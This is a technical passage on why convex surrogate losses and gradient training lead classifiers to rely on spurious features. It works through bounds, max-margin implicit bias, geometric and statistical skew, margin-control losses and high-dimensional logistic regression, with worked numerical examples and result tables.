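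The linear bound applies when the class can produce any score at any point, as linear scores with an unlimited intercept can. But it still contains the minimizability gap, and a faster conversion from surrogate risk to 0-1 risk does not help when the surrogate risk cannot be reduced. The bound therefore does not prevent the failure on the six points. Solving the same two conditions for the loss above gives weights of 2.13 on x₁ and 31.3 on x₂. With these weights, the penalizers have a true margin of −0.29, and the error rate is again 0.50.

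### When some linear classifier has a good margin

Without assumptions about how well linear scores can fit, no convex loss has a useful guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues prove this with the one-feature construction described earlier, in which a share 1 − ν of cases lies at distance M from zero on the correct side and a share ν lies at distance 1 on the wrong side. The derivative of the expected loss at a weight of zero is φ′(0) times the average of y·x, which is

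(1 − ν)·M − ν.

Since φ′(0) is negative, the trained weight has the same sign as this average. When M is below ν/(1 − ν), which is 0.11 for ν = 0.1, the weight is negative and the classifier gets a fraction 1 − ν of cases wrong. The threshold does not depend on the loss, so a single distribution produces this error for every calibrated convex loss, unlike in Long and Servedio's construction.

A guarantee becomes possible if some linear classifier gets most cases right by a clear margin. Scale the features so that no feature vector is longer than 1. Suppose that a reference classifier has weights of length at most B, scores between −B and B, and a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of cases. The geometric distance of those other cases from the boundary is then at least 1/B. On the exceptional cases, the reference classifier's hinge loss is at most B + 1. On the rest it is zero, so its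 hinge risk is at most (B + 1)ν. The trained classifier's hinge risk is no higher, and the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss. The trained classifier's error rate is therefore at most

(B + 1)·ν.

For B = 10 and ν = 1%, the limit is 11%. A distribution with one feature shows how much of this allowance hinge-loss training can use up:

| x | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 | 93.6% |
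| −0.1 | −1 | 5.4% |
| −1 | +1 | 1% |

The score 10x errs only on the last row, but its loss there is 11, so its hinge risk is 0.110. A constant score of 1 has a loss of 2 on the second row and zero elsewhere, so its risk is 0.108, and no linear score has a lower risk. The trained classifier therefore gives the feature zero weight, predicts +1 in every case and errs on 5.4% of cases, over five times as many as the reference.

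Ben-David and colleagues prove that for every convex loss, some distribution produces an error rate of at least (B + 1)ν/2 or one half, whichever is smaller. So when the hinge guarantee is below 1, no convex loss can improve on it by more than a factor of two.

Other losses can be far worse. The lower bound grows like B² for the squared hinge loss and exponentially in B for the exponential loss. (The paper prints the exponential bound with e^B, but its general formula gives e^((B − 1)/4).) The logistic loss behaves like the hinge loss when B is large, since both grow linearly for wrong predictions. The next distribution, worked out for this comparison, has B = 40 and ν = 0.1%:

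| x | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | +1 | 59.9% |
| −0.025 | −1 | 40% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.1% |

The hinge guarantee is 4.1%, and the classifiers trained with hinge and logistic loss err only on the last row. The exponential loss gives a score of about 0.23 + 3.34x, which is positive at x = −0.025, so the classifier errs on 40.1% of cases. Giving the first two rows a margin of 1 would require a weight of 40, which would raise the loss on each case in the last row to e⁴⁰.

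These guarantees are informative only when exceptional cases are very rare. On the six noisy points, the classifier 100·x₁ has a margin of at least 1 on every case whose label was not flipped, so B = 100 and ν = 0.1. The limit (B + 1)ν is then 10.1, which rules out nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The noise rate would have to be below 1% for the limit to be less than 1.

No linear classifier matches the Bayes rule in either table or in the one-feature construction, so the comparison is only with a good linear classifier. The single feature in that construction is a core feature, and the errors come from giving it too little weight.

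### Features that are well spread out

The failures so far depend on tight clusters of cases near the boundary. For more regular features, researchers compare the trained classifier's error with OPT, the lowest 0-1 risk of any linear classifier without an intercept. The usual conditions exclude isolated clusters by requiring the projection of the features onto any two-dimensional subspace to have a density that is bounded above and does not vanish near the origin.

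*Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) starts from two earlier results for such features. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that for any convex loss that never increases with the margin, the error can be as large as a constant times OPT·log(1/OPT), even when the features have a log-concave density. Frei and colleagues showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches an error of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. These results left a wide gap, since √OPT is one in a thousand when OPT is one in a million.

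Ji and colleagues closed it by constructing a distribution on which logistic regression does as badly as √OPT. It has two features and four parts:

| Part | Location | Label | Share when OPT = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy squares | Around (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | Opposite of the sign of x₁ | 0.01% |
| Thin strips | Within √OPT of the line x₁ = 0, where x₂ has the same sign as x₁ | Sign of x₁ | 2% |
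| Balancing squares | Around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | Sign of x₁ | 0.7% |
| Disc | Spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 | Sign of x₁ | 97.3% |

The classifier sign(x₁) misclassifies points only in the noisy squares, so its error rate is OPT. The balancing squares are included only to give the two features equal variance.

The logistic minimiser tilts away from x₁ because this lowers the loss on cases near the boundary. Almost all labels match the sign of x₁, so a longer weight vector lowers the loss on most cases. But the noisy squares have large negative margins, which grow with the weights, and this limits the length to roughly 1/√OPT. At that length, cases in the thin strips beside the boundary still have margins of only about 1, so a larger margin would noticeably reduce their loss. A positive weight on x₂ provides one, since x₂ has the same sign as the label throughout the strips. It also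 lowers the loss on the noisy squares. The disc and the balancing squares are symmetric in x₂, so their loss barely changes until the tilt grows.

Ji and colleagues prove that the resulting angle is at least √OPT/30. A tilt by that angle mislabels a share √OPT/(30π) of the disc, which holds more than half of all cases, so the error rate is at least

√OPT/(60π).

This bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.00003. The theorem therefore describes how fast errors shrink as the labels become cleaner, and its constant implies nothing about a problem with, say, 1% noise. The constant is also very conservative. Solving the minimisation approximately for small OPT gives a tilt of about 0.85·√OPT. At OPT = 0.0001, this tilt adds about 0.27 percentage points to an error rate of 0.01%, whereas the theorem guarantees only that the total is at least 0.005%.

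As in the work of Ben-David and colleagues, the comparison is with a good linear classifier, not the Bayes rule. Inside the noisy squares, the label opposite to the sign of x₁ is more likely, so the Bayes rule predicts that label and needs x₂ to locate the squares. This makes x₂, which receives the harmful weight, a core feature. As with the six points, though, the second feature raises small margins that x₁ cannot raise without a large loss elsewhere.

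A mild smoothness condition removes the √OPT behaviour. The density in any two dimensions must change only gradually with direction at any given distance from the origin. The thin strips violate this condition because they end abruptly at the line x₁ = 0. A smooth density would put nearly as many cases just across that line, with the same x₂ and the opposite label, and their pull on the weight of x₂ would almost cancel that of the strips. Ji and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the logistic minimiser's error is at most a constant times OPT if the features are bounded. If the features are unbounded but have exponentially thin tails, the bound has extra logarithmic factors.

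For distributions without this smoothness, they propose a two-step repair. The first step is ordinary logistic regression, which finds a direction v at an angle of order √OPT or less from the best one. The second step runs stochastic gradient descent from v on the loss max(0, −m), a hinge loss with its corner at 0 instead of 1. A correctly classified case has zero loss however small its margin, so the strips stop affecting the weights once their predictions are right. All-zero weights would minimise this loss trivially, so the algorithm allows only weights w with w·v ≥ 1.

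The error then falls to order OPT for bounded features, or order OPT·log(1/OPT) for features with exponentially thin tails, plus a term that shrinks with more data. This guarantee applies to the best classifier produced during the second step, which may not be the last one, so a user would need separate labelled examples to identify it.

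## Separable data and the max-margin solution

In most of the examples so far, misclassified cases kept the weights finite, because larger weights would have increased the loss on those cases too much. When some linear classifier labels every training case correctly, nothing limits the weights like this. The logistic and exponential losses then have no minimiser, and the resulting classifier depends on the training algorithm. Gradient descent moves towards the max-margin classifier, which can use a feature the Bayes rule ignores even when a core feature gives every label correctly.

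Using a feature that the Bayes rule ignores can cause errors on new cases from the training distribution. It can also cause errors, often many more, after the feature's relation to the label changes.

### Why the weights keep growing

Suppose some weights give every training case a positive margin. Scaling them up increases every margin in proportion, so the logistic and exponential losses approach zero without reaching it. The hinge loss reaches zero once every margin is at least 1. A hard-margin linear SVM picks the smallest weights that meet this condition, and these weights define the max-margin classifier.

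Gradient descent on logistic or exponential loss also ends up in the max-margin direction, although neither loss penalizes large weights. With exponential loss, each case pulls the weights towards y·x with a strength of e^(−m), where m is its margin. A case with margin 10 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with margin 15. Late in training, almost all the pull comes from the cases with the smallest margins, so the weights become a positive combination of those cases' y·x vectors, which is the form the max-margin classifier takes.

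Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if the steps are small enough, the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin direction from any starting point, which researchers call the implicit bias of gradient descent. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) restates the rates. After t steps, the training loss is of order 1/t and the length of the weight vector is of order log t. The angle to the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t, apart from smaller factors. Halving the angle therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion.

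### A small example

Multiplying each case's features by its label puts a case and its mirror image at the same point. Suppose the training data then consist of two points:

- near cases at (0.2, 1)
- far cases at (1, −1)

The sign of x₁ always gives the right label, so the Bayes rule can ignore x₂. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that satisfy

0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives 1.2w₁ ≥ 2, so w₁ is at least 5/3. The shortest weight vector that meets both conditions is (5/3, 2/3), with length 1.80. A classifier that used x₁ alone would need a weight of 5 to give the near cases a margin of 1. Using x₂ allows smaller weights because it increases the margin of the near cases, and the far cases would have more margin than they need without it.

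Like the Bayes rule, this classifier makes no errors on the training distribution. But it misclassifies a new case at (0.2, −1) with label +1, because the score is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If half of all cases are near and x₂ later reverses its sign everywhere, the error rate rises from 0 to 50%. If x₂ becomes a coin flip instead, the error rate is 25%.

The result also depends on the units of x₂. If x₂ is ten times smaller in both training and later data, the max-margin weights are (4, 2), and the new case at (0.2, −0.1) gets a score of 0.6, which has the correct sign. A small feature needs a large weight to have much effect on the score, so the max-margin classifier relies less on that feature.

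### What happens early in training

Since the angle shrinks so slowly, it matters how much of the bias appears within a realistic number of steps. In Bao's simulations, the weights turned most of the way towards the max-margin direction while their length was still growing. Bao proves that the cosine of the angle first rises at a rate governed by log log t, and that it cannot rise faster in that stage. The proof covers the logistic and exponential losses with small steps, but not large ones.

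However, the early guarantee ensures only a modest cosine with the max-margin direction. With features scaled to length at most 1, the guaranteed cosine is roughly γ in general and √γ for favourable data, where γ is the distance from the max-margin boundary to the closest case. In the small example, γ is 0.39 and √γ is 0.63. The direction that uses x₁ alone has a cosine of 0.93 with the max-margin direction, which exceeds both values, so the guarantee doesn't establish whether x₂ has a harmful weight.

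Suppose the near and far cases are equally common, and gradient descent on the exponential loss starts from zero. The features multiplied by the label average (0.6, 0), so x₂ gets no weight at first. The far cases soon have larger margins, so the near cases dominate the gradient and w₂ rises. Once w₂ exceeds 0.2w₁, the classifier misclassifies a near case with x₂ reversed. By direct calculation, this happens when the step size times the number of steps is about 2. Stopping earlier would avoid the error, but in other data the weight on a feature the Bayes rule ignores is largest at the start.

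### Tasks that ought to be easy

One might expect a classifier to use an ignored feature only when the core features are noisy or hard to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, set out to rule out such explanations. They define an easy task by five constraints:

1. The core features determine the label without error.
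2. The core features have the same distribution in training and later use.
3. Among cases with the same label, the ignored feature is independent of the core features.
4. The ignored feature takes only two values in training, +B and −B.
5. The core and ignored features are separate inputs, not mixed together.

Each constraint excludes a known cause of failure. Without constraint 1, for example, the Bayes rule may depend on the extra feature. The small example above violates constraint 3 because x₂ agrees with the label in near cases and disagrees in far ones.

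In the simplest easy task, the core feature x₁ equals the label, and x₂ is B times the label with probability p and −B times the label otherwise. Images of cows and camels might be similar, with most cows on grass and most camels on sand. The data contain only four points, with two possible margins, w₁ + B·w₂ and w₁ − B·w₂. The max-margin solution is the weight vector with the smallest norm for which both margins are at least 1, which requires w₁ ≥ 1 + B·|w₂|. Any weight on x₂ also increases w₁, so the solution is (1, 0), however strong the correlation. Yet classifiers trained on real images with this kind of correlation do use the background. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of the data, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

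### Geometric skew

The majority are the cases where the ignored feature agrees with the label, and the minority are the rest. Nagarajan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the norm of the max-margin classifier's weights grew as they added training cases. They suspect this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder cases, but they take the pattern as given.

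If the minority is small, it contains few hard cases, and core-feature weights with a small norm are enough to fit it. The classifier can then use the feature the Bayes rule ignores to fit the majority. The combined weight vector can have a smaller norm than one that fits all the data with core features alone.

Let R be the length of the core weights needed for the minority divided by the length needed for all the data. For B = 1 and leaving out some small terms, the theorem bounds the weight on the ignored feature:

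1 − 2√R ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/R − 1.

When R is close to zero, the weight on the feature the Bayes rule ignores is at least about 1. Reversing that feature then lowers a majority case's margin by about 2, which is enough to misclassify a case whose margin was 1. When R is 1, the upper bound on the weight is zero, so the classifier doesn't use the feature.

Nagarajan and colleagues do not intend the bounds to be numerically tight. In the small example, the core weight must be 1 for the far cases and 5 for all cases, so R is 0.2. The theorem puts w₂ between about 0.1 and 4, and the true value is 0.67. The proof supports a better lower bound than the one in the theorem, with roughly R in place of √R, which gives 0.55 in this example. The proof uses only the training set, so it applies here even though constraint 3 fails.

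Within the five constraints, geometric skew arises from limited data. Suppose that x₁ has magnitude 0.2 in 10% of cases and 1 in the rest, and that x₂ independently agrees with the label in 98% of cases. Only 0.2% of cases then have both a small x₁ and an x₂ that disagrees with the label. A sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none of these cases, in which case the max-margin weights without an intercept are almost certainly (5/3, 2/3), as before. A single such case would change the weights to (5, 0).

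When the sample contains none of these cases, the classifier misclassifies exactly these cases, so its error rate on the training distribution is 0.2%. A test set of a few hundred cases from that distribution might not reveal any errors. If x₂ later agrees with the label in only 2% of cases, the error rate rises to 9.8%.

### Statistical skew

The four-point task has no geometric skew, but gradient descent still keeps a nonzero weight on x₂ for a long time. At the start, all cases have the same loss, so the weights move along the average of y·x, which is (1, (2p − 1)B). With p = 0.95 and B = 1, the weight on x₂ is initially 90% of the weight on x₁.

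For the exponential loss and very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the four-point case exactly. With B = 1,

w₁ + w₂ = log(1 + 2pt) and w₁ − w₂ = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The weight on x₂ levels off at half the log-odds of agreement, which is 1.47 for p = 0.95. The weight on x₁ keeps growing logarithmically, so the ratio of the x₂ weight to the x₁ weight falls very slowly. The table compares this with the small example of near and far cases.

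| Training time | w₂/w₁, four points with p = 0.95 | w₂/w₁, near and far cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Limit (max-margin) | 0 | 0.40 |

Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result to any easy task in which the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority of the training set. The share of the score that comes from the feature the Bayes rule ignores again falls like 1/log t, times a factor that grows with that feature's correlation with the label and is zero when they are uncorrelated.

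In the four-point case, the weight on x₂ causes no errors under either distribution, because w₂ always stays below w₁. Errors appear only if x₂, the feature the Bayes rule ignores, takes larger values after training. With the weights reached at training time 100, tripling x₂ would cause an error wherever x₂ disagrees with the label, which is 5% of cases if the correlation stays the same and 95% if it reverses.

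### Experiments with changed data

The damage was substantial for a linear classifier on a real data set. Nagarajan and colleagues used survey data to predict obesity levels from 20 features. Public transport use was almost unrelated to the label, and a max-margin classifier trained on the original data gave it almost no weight and made no test errors. They then drew a biased training set in which public transport use agreed with the label in 581 cases and disagreed in 10.

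The new max-margin classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% accurate where it disagreed. Its error rate is about 1.2% if the two groups appear in the same proportions as in the biased training set, and about 42% if those proportions are reversed. The biased set was about half the size of the original, which may explain some of the errors but hardly explains the gap between the groups.

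Their image experiments used neural networks, to which the theorems do not apply directly:

- They added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with a colour that matched the class in half the training images. Accuracy fell by at least 10 points when the relation changed.
- They tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue, except for 0.1% that they tinted green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy on all-green test images was at least 20 points lower. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.
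- They added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class, and made it brighter in testing. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points.

The cats-and-dogs example shows that a feature can be harmful without being visibly correlated with the label. Subtracting the green channel from the blue channel gives a copy of the picture in a blue image, which a classifier can use to recognise the animal, but gives a negative of the picture in a green image. Constraint 5 fails for the brightened line because the affected channel also holds a faint copy of the image. When Nagarajan and colleagues erased that copy, brightening the line no longer reduced accuracy.

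One experiment isolated statistical skew by including two versions of every image, one with the added feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing, then duplicating the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication does not change which images are hardest to classify, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Yet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with the duplicates depended more on the added feature than networks trained without them. The CIFAR-10 network trained without duplicates was also not fully robust, which suggests another cause in neural networks.

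### When noise features help the shortcut

Nagarajan and colleagues show when an ignored feature gets a weight, but not how many errors follow. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, make this criticism and look for conditions under which the errors must be frequent. Their model has three kinds of feature:

- a core feature equal to the label y
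- an ignored feature B·z, where z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise
- d − 2 independent standard normal features, which are pure noise.

A logistic regression model trained by gradient descent on 1,000 cases with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9 labelled all the training cases correctly. On new data with ρ = 0.1, its accuracy was still under 40% after 50,000 passes through the training set.

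This classifier also did poorly on the training distribution. It classified about 90% of new cases correctly when z agreed with the label and about 30% when z disagreed. This gives an error rate of 16% before the correlation reverses and 64% after. A classifier using only the core feature would make no errors under either distribution.

Noise features let the classifier fit every training case while still relying on the ignored feature. Because B is large, the ignored feature gives most cases a large margin with only a small weight, but it misclassifies the minority. The classifier can correct each minority training case by adding a multiple of that case's label-signed noise to the weights. This raises the case's own margin in proportion to d, but changes the margin of any other case by a random amount that grows only like √d. With many noise features, the classifier can therefore memorise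 the minority training cases with relatively little effect on the majority, but the memorised noise doesn't help it classify new minority cases.

Puli and colleagues prove that with k minority cases among n, the max-margin weights satisfy B·w_z > w_y with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that

- n is large enough and k is below n/10
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n)
- B > C₂·√(d/k).

Here w_z and w_y are the weights on the ignored and core features. When the inequality holds, accuracy on new minority cases is at most 50%.

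A corollary states that this can happen with fewer features than training cases, which matters because earlier explanations often attributed it to an excess of features. But C₁ is more than five million in the proof. For the run with 1,000 cases, about 100 of them in the minority, the theorem would apply only with over four billion features. For d to be below n, the minority would have to be smaller than about one case in 100 million. The theorem therefore doesn't cover practical sizes, where the evidence comes from the simulation.

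The simulations also suggest that the effect can disappear quickly. In another run, with 1,000 cases and 200 features, the classifier still put a positive weight on the ignored feature, but its test accuracy was 100%. Memorising noise no longer helps the classifier when there are far more cases than features.

### Equal margins instead of large ones

The core feature in this model gives every case the same margin, but the ignored feature raises some margins and lowers others. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for equal margins. They prove that if d < n, then with probability 1 a linear classifier with the same positive margin on every training case puts weight only on the core feature. If it put weight on noise, its weights would have to satisfy more random equations than there are weights to adjust.

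They call losses with this aim margin control. Each loss falls as the margin grows, up to a point, and then rises. They tested four:

- The σ-damp loss applies the logistic loss to m·(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and T is a constant. It is lowest at a margin of 1.278T. (The paper's main text gives 0.278T, which is the largest value of the damped margin.)
- The σ-stitch loss is the logistic loss up to a threshold u, and its mirror image beyond it.
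- The marg-log loss adds λ·log(1 + f²) to the logistic loss, where f is the score.
- Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed for other reasons, adds λ·f².

On the linear data with 300 features, margin control brought accuracy after the reversal to 100% or close to it within 5,000 passes.

Puli and colleagues also trained neural networks on three standard data sets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird, which correlates with the background. In CelebA, it is hair colour, which correlates with gender, and in CivilComments, it is whether a comment is toxic, which correlates with mentions of certain groups. The table gives the lowest accuracy across combinations of label and shortcut. It includes two existing methods, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which first train a model to find the cases where the shortcut fails.

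| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuned with group labels** | | | |
| Ordinary logistic loss | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 | 75.2 | 69.9 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 | 81.1 | 68.8 |
| Four margin-control losses | 75.9–80.5 | 79.4–82.8 | 67.8–69.9 |
| **Tuned without group labels** | | | |
| Ordinary logistic loss | 69.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
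| Just Train Twice | 71.7 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 60.0 | 67.8 | 61.4 |
| Four margin-control losses | 74.5–78.7 | 70.3–76.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

These figures measure error under a changed distribution, since the worst group's error rate is the highest that any change in the groups' frequencies could produce. It is a poor guide to error on the training distribution, where the worst group may be rare. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but all four losses did better than the ordinary logistic loss on every data set.

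The theorem depends on the core feature having the same size in every case. In the small example with near and far cases, equal margins require 0.2w₁ + w₂ = w₁ − w₂, which gives w₂ = 0.4w₁. This is again the max-margin direction, with the same error on the reversed near case, and a margin-control loss would also have its minimum there. Equal margins force the ignored feature's weight to zero only when the core feature alone can give every case the same margin, which it could not do on the six noisy points in the worked case.

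### How far this carries over to neural networks

Puli and colleagues found the same failure in a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on 3,000 cases with 100 features. After 40,000 passes, its training loss was below 10⁻¹⁰, but its accuracy on reversed data was under 40%. Margin control raised that accuracy to 100%. The core feature was still linear, so the experiment did not test what happens when a network must learn a more complicated one.

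LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The label depends on the product of two ±1 features, and a third feature agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. A linear classifier cannot represent the Bayes rule here, as in the earlier example with two coin flips, but a network with four hidden units can. LaBonte and Muthukumar train a larger one-hidden-layer network with the logistic loss, using new cases at every step.

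The network first learns the third feature, exponentially fast. The majority cases then have large margins and small gradients, which slows learning of the product. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of features grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the product if the third feature were absent. With λ at 1%, a classifier that follows the third feature errs on 1% of cases in training and on 99% if the correlation reverses.

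This resembles statistical skew more than geometric skew, because the network trains on fresh cases and so has nothing to memorise, and the proof doesn't use the max-margin limit. The result covers only extreme correlations. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the product too, while keeping the third feature.

For a linear classifier trained with small enough steps, the step size affects only how fast the weights approach the max-margin direction, but in neural networks it also affects which features the network uses. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on tasks where the core feature determines the label and the shortcut is only partly reliable. Larger steps consistently gave higher accuracy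 on data without the shortcut correlation, until they were so large that training broke down.

The proposed explanation is that large steps quickly increase the scores, so a network that follows the shortcut makes confident mistakes on minority cases. A case with margin −2 has 17 times the logistic loss of a case with margin +2, but at margins of −6 and +6 the ratio is about 2,400. A few minority cases can therefore dominate the gradient and move the network away from the shortcut. In the experiments, final accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority cases during training.

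Puli and colleagues had given an almost opposite explanation for a similar effect. On CelebA, the ordinary logistic loss did well only with particular combinations of step size and weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. They argue that large values of both keep margins from growing and so imitate margin control. The two explanations may apply to different settings, since Barsbey and colleagues mostly trained without weight decay. But the explanations conflict on whether large steps help by enlarging the scores or by restraining them, and a correlation with final accuracy can't show which is correct.

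## Weights that come from limited data

With unlimited data, logistic regression gives zero weight to a feature that is independent of the label and of the core features. In a finite training set, such a feature almost always has some chance correlation with the label, so it gets a small weight, and the effects of many such weights add up.

### Many cases per feature

When the number of features is fixed and the number of cases n grows, the fitted weights of logistic regression are approximately normal and centred on the true weights. Their covariance matrix is 1/n times the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, whose entries are E[η(1 − η)xᵢxⱼ]. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) starts from this textbook result.

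Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables, the log-odds are 2x₁, and p other features are irrelevant. For an irrelevant feature, the diagonal entry of the matrix is E[η(1 − η)] ≈ 0.151, and the entries linking it to other features are zero. The feature's weight therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√(0.151n), or about 2.6/√n.

With n = 10,000 and p = 100, each irrelevant weight has a standard deviation of 0.026, against a weight of about 2 on x₁. But the combined weight ratio t satisfies

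t² ≈ p·(6.6/n)/4 = 1.65·p/n,

so t is about 0.13 and the classifier disagrees with the Bayes rule on 4% of cases. With log-odds of slope k = 2, the quadratic cost formula k·t²/(4√(2π)) gives an excess 0-1 risk of about

0.33·p/n,

which is 0.33 percentage points here, on top of a Bayes risk of 22%. A fitted intercept adds as much as one more irrelevant feature.

The other losses can be compared in the same way. For a smooth loss φ, the large-sample variance of an irrelevant weight in this example is E[φ′(m)²]/(n·E[φ″(m)]²), where m is the margin under the population minimiser. For the hinge loss, the density of the margins at the kink replaces E[φ″(m)].

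| Loss | Excess 0-1 risk |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.33·p/n |
| Square | 0.34·p/n |
| Exponential | 0.36·p/n |
| Hinge | 0.40·p/n |

The differences are small compared with the effect of the type of label noise. If each label is instead the sign of x₁, flipped with probability 0.22, the Bayes risk is still 22%, but logistic regression with 100 irrelevant features and 10,000 cases has an error rate about 3.5 percentage points higher. The extra error is then proportional to t, and therefore to √(p/n). Halving it requires four times as many cases under constant noise, but only twice as many when the log-odds are linear.

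### When features are a fixed share of the cases

The large-sample formula becomes inaccurate when p is not small compared with n. Sur and Candès studied logistic regression with normal features as n and p grow in a fixed ratio. Their main example has 4,000 cases, 800 features and log-odds with variance 5. The fitted weights on the core features centre on 1.5 times their true values, and the weights on irrelevant features vary almost twice as much as the large-sample formula gives.

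The inflation alone doesn't change any predicted labels, but it makes the predicted probabilities too extreme. If the true log-odds are 2, the true probability of a positive label is 0.88. Inflating the log-odds by a factor of 1.5 raises the predicted probability to 0.95.

The extra errors depend on how the noise in the weights compares with the inflated signal. If σ is the standard deviation of an irrelevant weight multiplied by √n, α is the inflation factor, and γ² is the variance of the log-odds, then

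t² = (p/n)·σ²/(α²γ²).

The table applies this to the values of α and σ that Sur and Candès report, with γ² = 5. The extra errors come from integrating the exact expression numerically, because the quadratic formula overstates them at these tilts. Rotating the normal features doesn't change their distribution, so the results also hold when a single core feature carries the whole signal.

| | p/n = 0.1 | p/n = 0.2 |
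|---|---|---|
| Inflation of the core weights, α | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| σ, classical formula | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| σ, high-dimensional theory | 3.35 | 4.74 |
| Weight ratio t | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Extra errors, using classical weights | 2.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Extra errors, high-dimensional theory | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

The Bayes risk in this example is about 20%. Sur and Candès mention a common belief that logistic regression is reasonably safe with five or ten cases per feature. At ten cases per feature, the classical formula predicts the number of extra errors fairly well, but the classifier still makes three extra errors per hundred predictions.

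Significance tests are affected more. In the example with 800 features, the standard likelihood-ratio test wrongly rejected a weight of zero in 10.8% of trials at the 5% level, and in 3.3% at the 1% level. Someone using the test to remove irrelevant features would keep too many of them. Sur and Candès derive a corrected test, which had the right error rates in their simulations. Their theory also matched simulated genetic data, in which each feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2.

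### Separable by chance

As p/n rises further, the irrelevant features eventually make the training data separable. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, find where this happens for normal features. If the two labels are equally common, the threshold is

p/n = min over t of E[ max(0, tV − Z)² ],

where V is the label times the core score, scaled to variance 1 before the label is applied, and Z is an independent standard normal variable. Below the threshold, the probability that the data are separable tends to zero as n grows, and above it the probability tends to one.

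The formula comes from a geometric argument. The vectors that irrelevant features can add to the n margins form a random subspace of about p dimensions. The data are separable if adding some vector in that subspace to a multiple of the core margins makes every margin positive. The expression on the right measures how far a random vector typically lies from the set of vectors that meet this condition, and a subspace with more dimensions than this almost always contains a vector from the set.

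If the labels are unrelated to every feature, the minimum is at t = 0 and the threshold is 1/2. A stronger signal lowers the threshold, because the core features then help separate the classes. For log-odds of 2x₁, the threshold is about 0.345. With 1,000 cases and 400 irrelevant features, some linear classifier will therefore almost certainly label every training case correctly, although the Bayes rule errs on 22% of cases. The logistic loss then has no minimiser, and gradient descent moves towards the max-margin classifier.

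Unequal classes also lower the threshold. When 90% of labels are positive and no feature is informative, the formula gives a threshold of 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 cases, no data set was separable when p/n was below 0.24, and all were when it was above 0.28.

For logistic regression, a sample large enough to make separation unlikely is also large enough for the excess logistic risk to be of order p/n. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) calls this agreement an exception. In Poisson regression, a model for counts, the maximum likelihood estimate exists over a range of sample sizes at which it doesn't yet meet the corresponding risk bound.

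### Three losses on two Gaussian clusters

Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, compare losses on data from two Gaussian clusters, one for each label. The cluster centres are opposite points at distance 1 from the origin, and every feature has noise of variance Δ. Only the direction joining the centres is informative, so if the axes are rotated to put x₁ along it, the other d − 1 features are pure noise and the Bayes rule ignores them.

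Mignacco and colleagues derive exact equations for the error of any convex loss as n and d grow in a fixed ratio. The paper presents the results as curves. Solving the equations for Δ = 1, equal clusters, ten cases per feature and no penalty on the weights gives these errors:

| Classifier | Error | Above the Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule, which knows the centres | 15.9% | – |
| Best possible from the training cases | 17.0% | 1.1 points |
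| Square loss | 18.3% | 2.4 points |
| Logistic loss | 18.7% | 2.8 points |
| Hinge loss | 19.1% | 3.2 points |

The paper uses "Bayes-optimal" for the second row, so its curves show a smaller shortfall than a comparison with the Bayes rule would.

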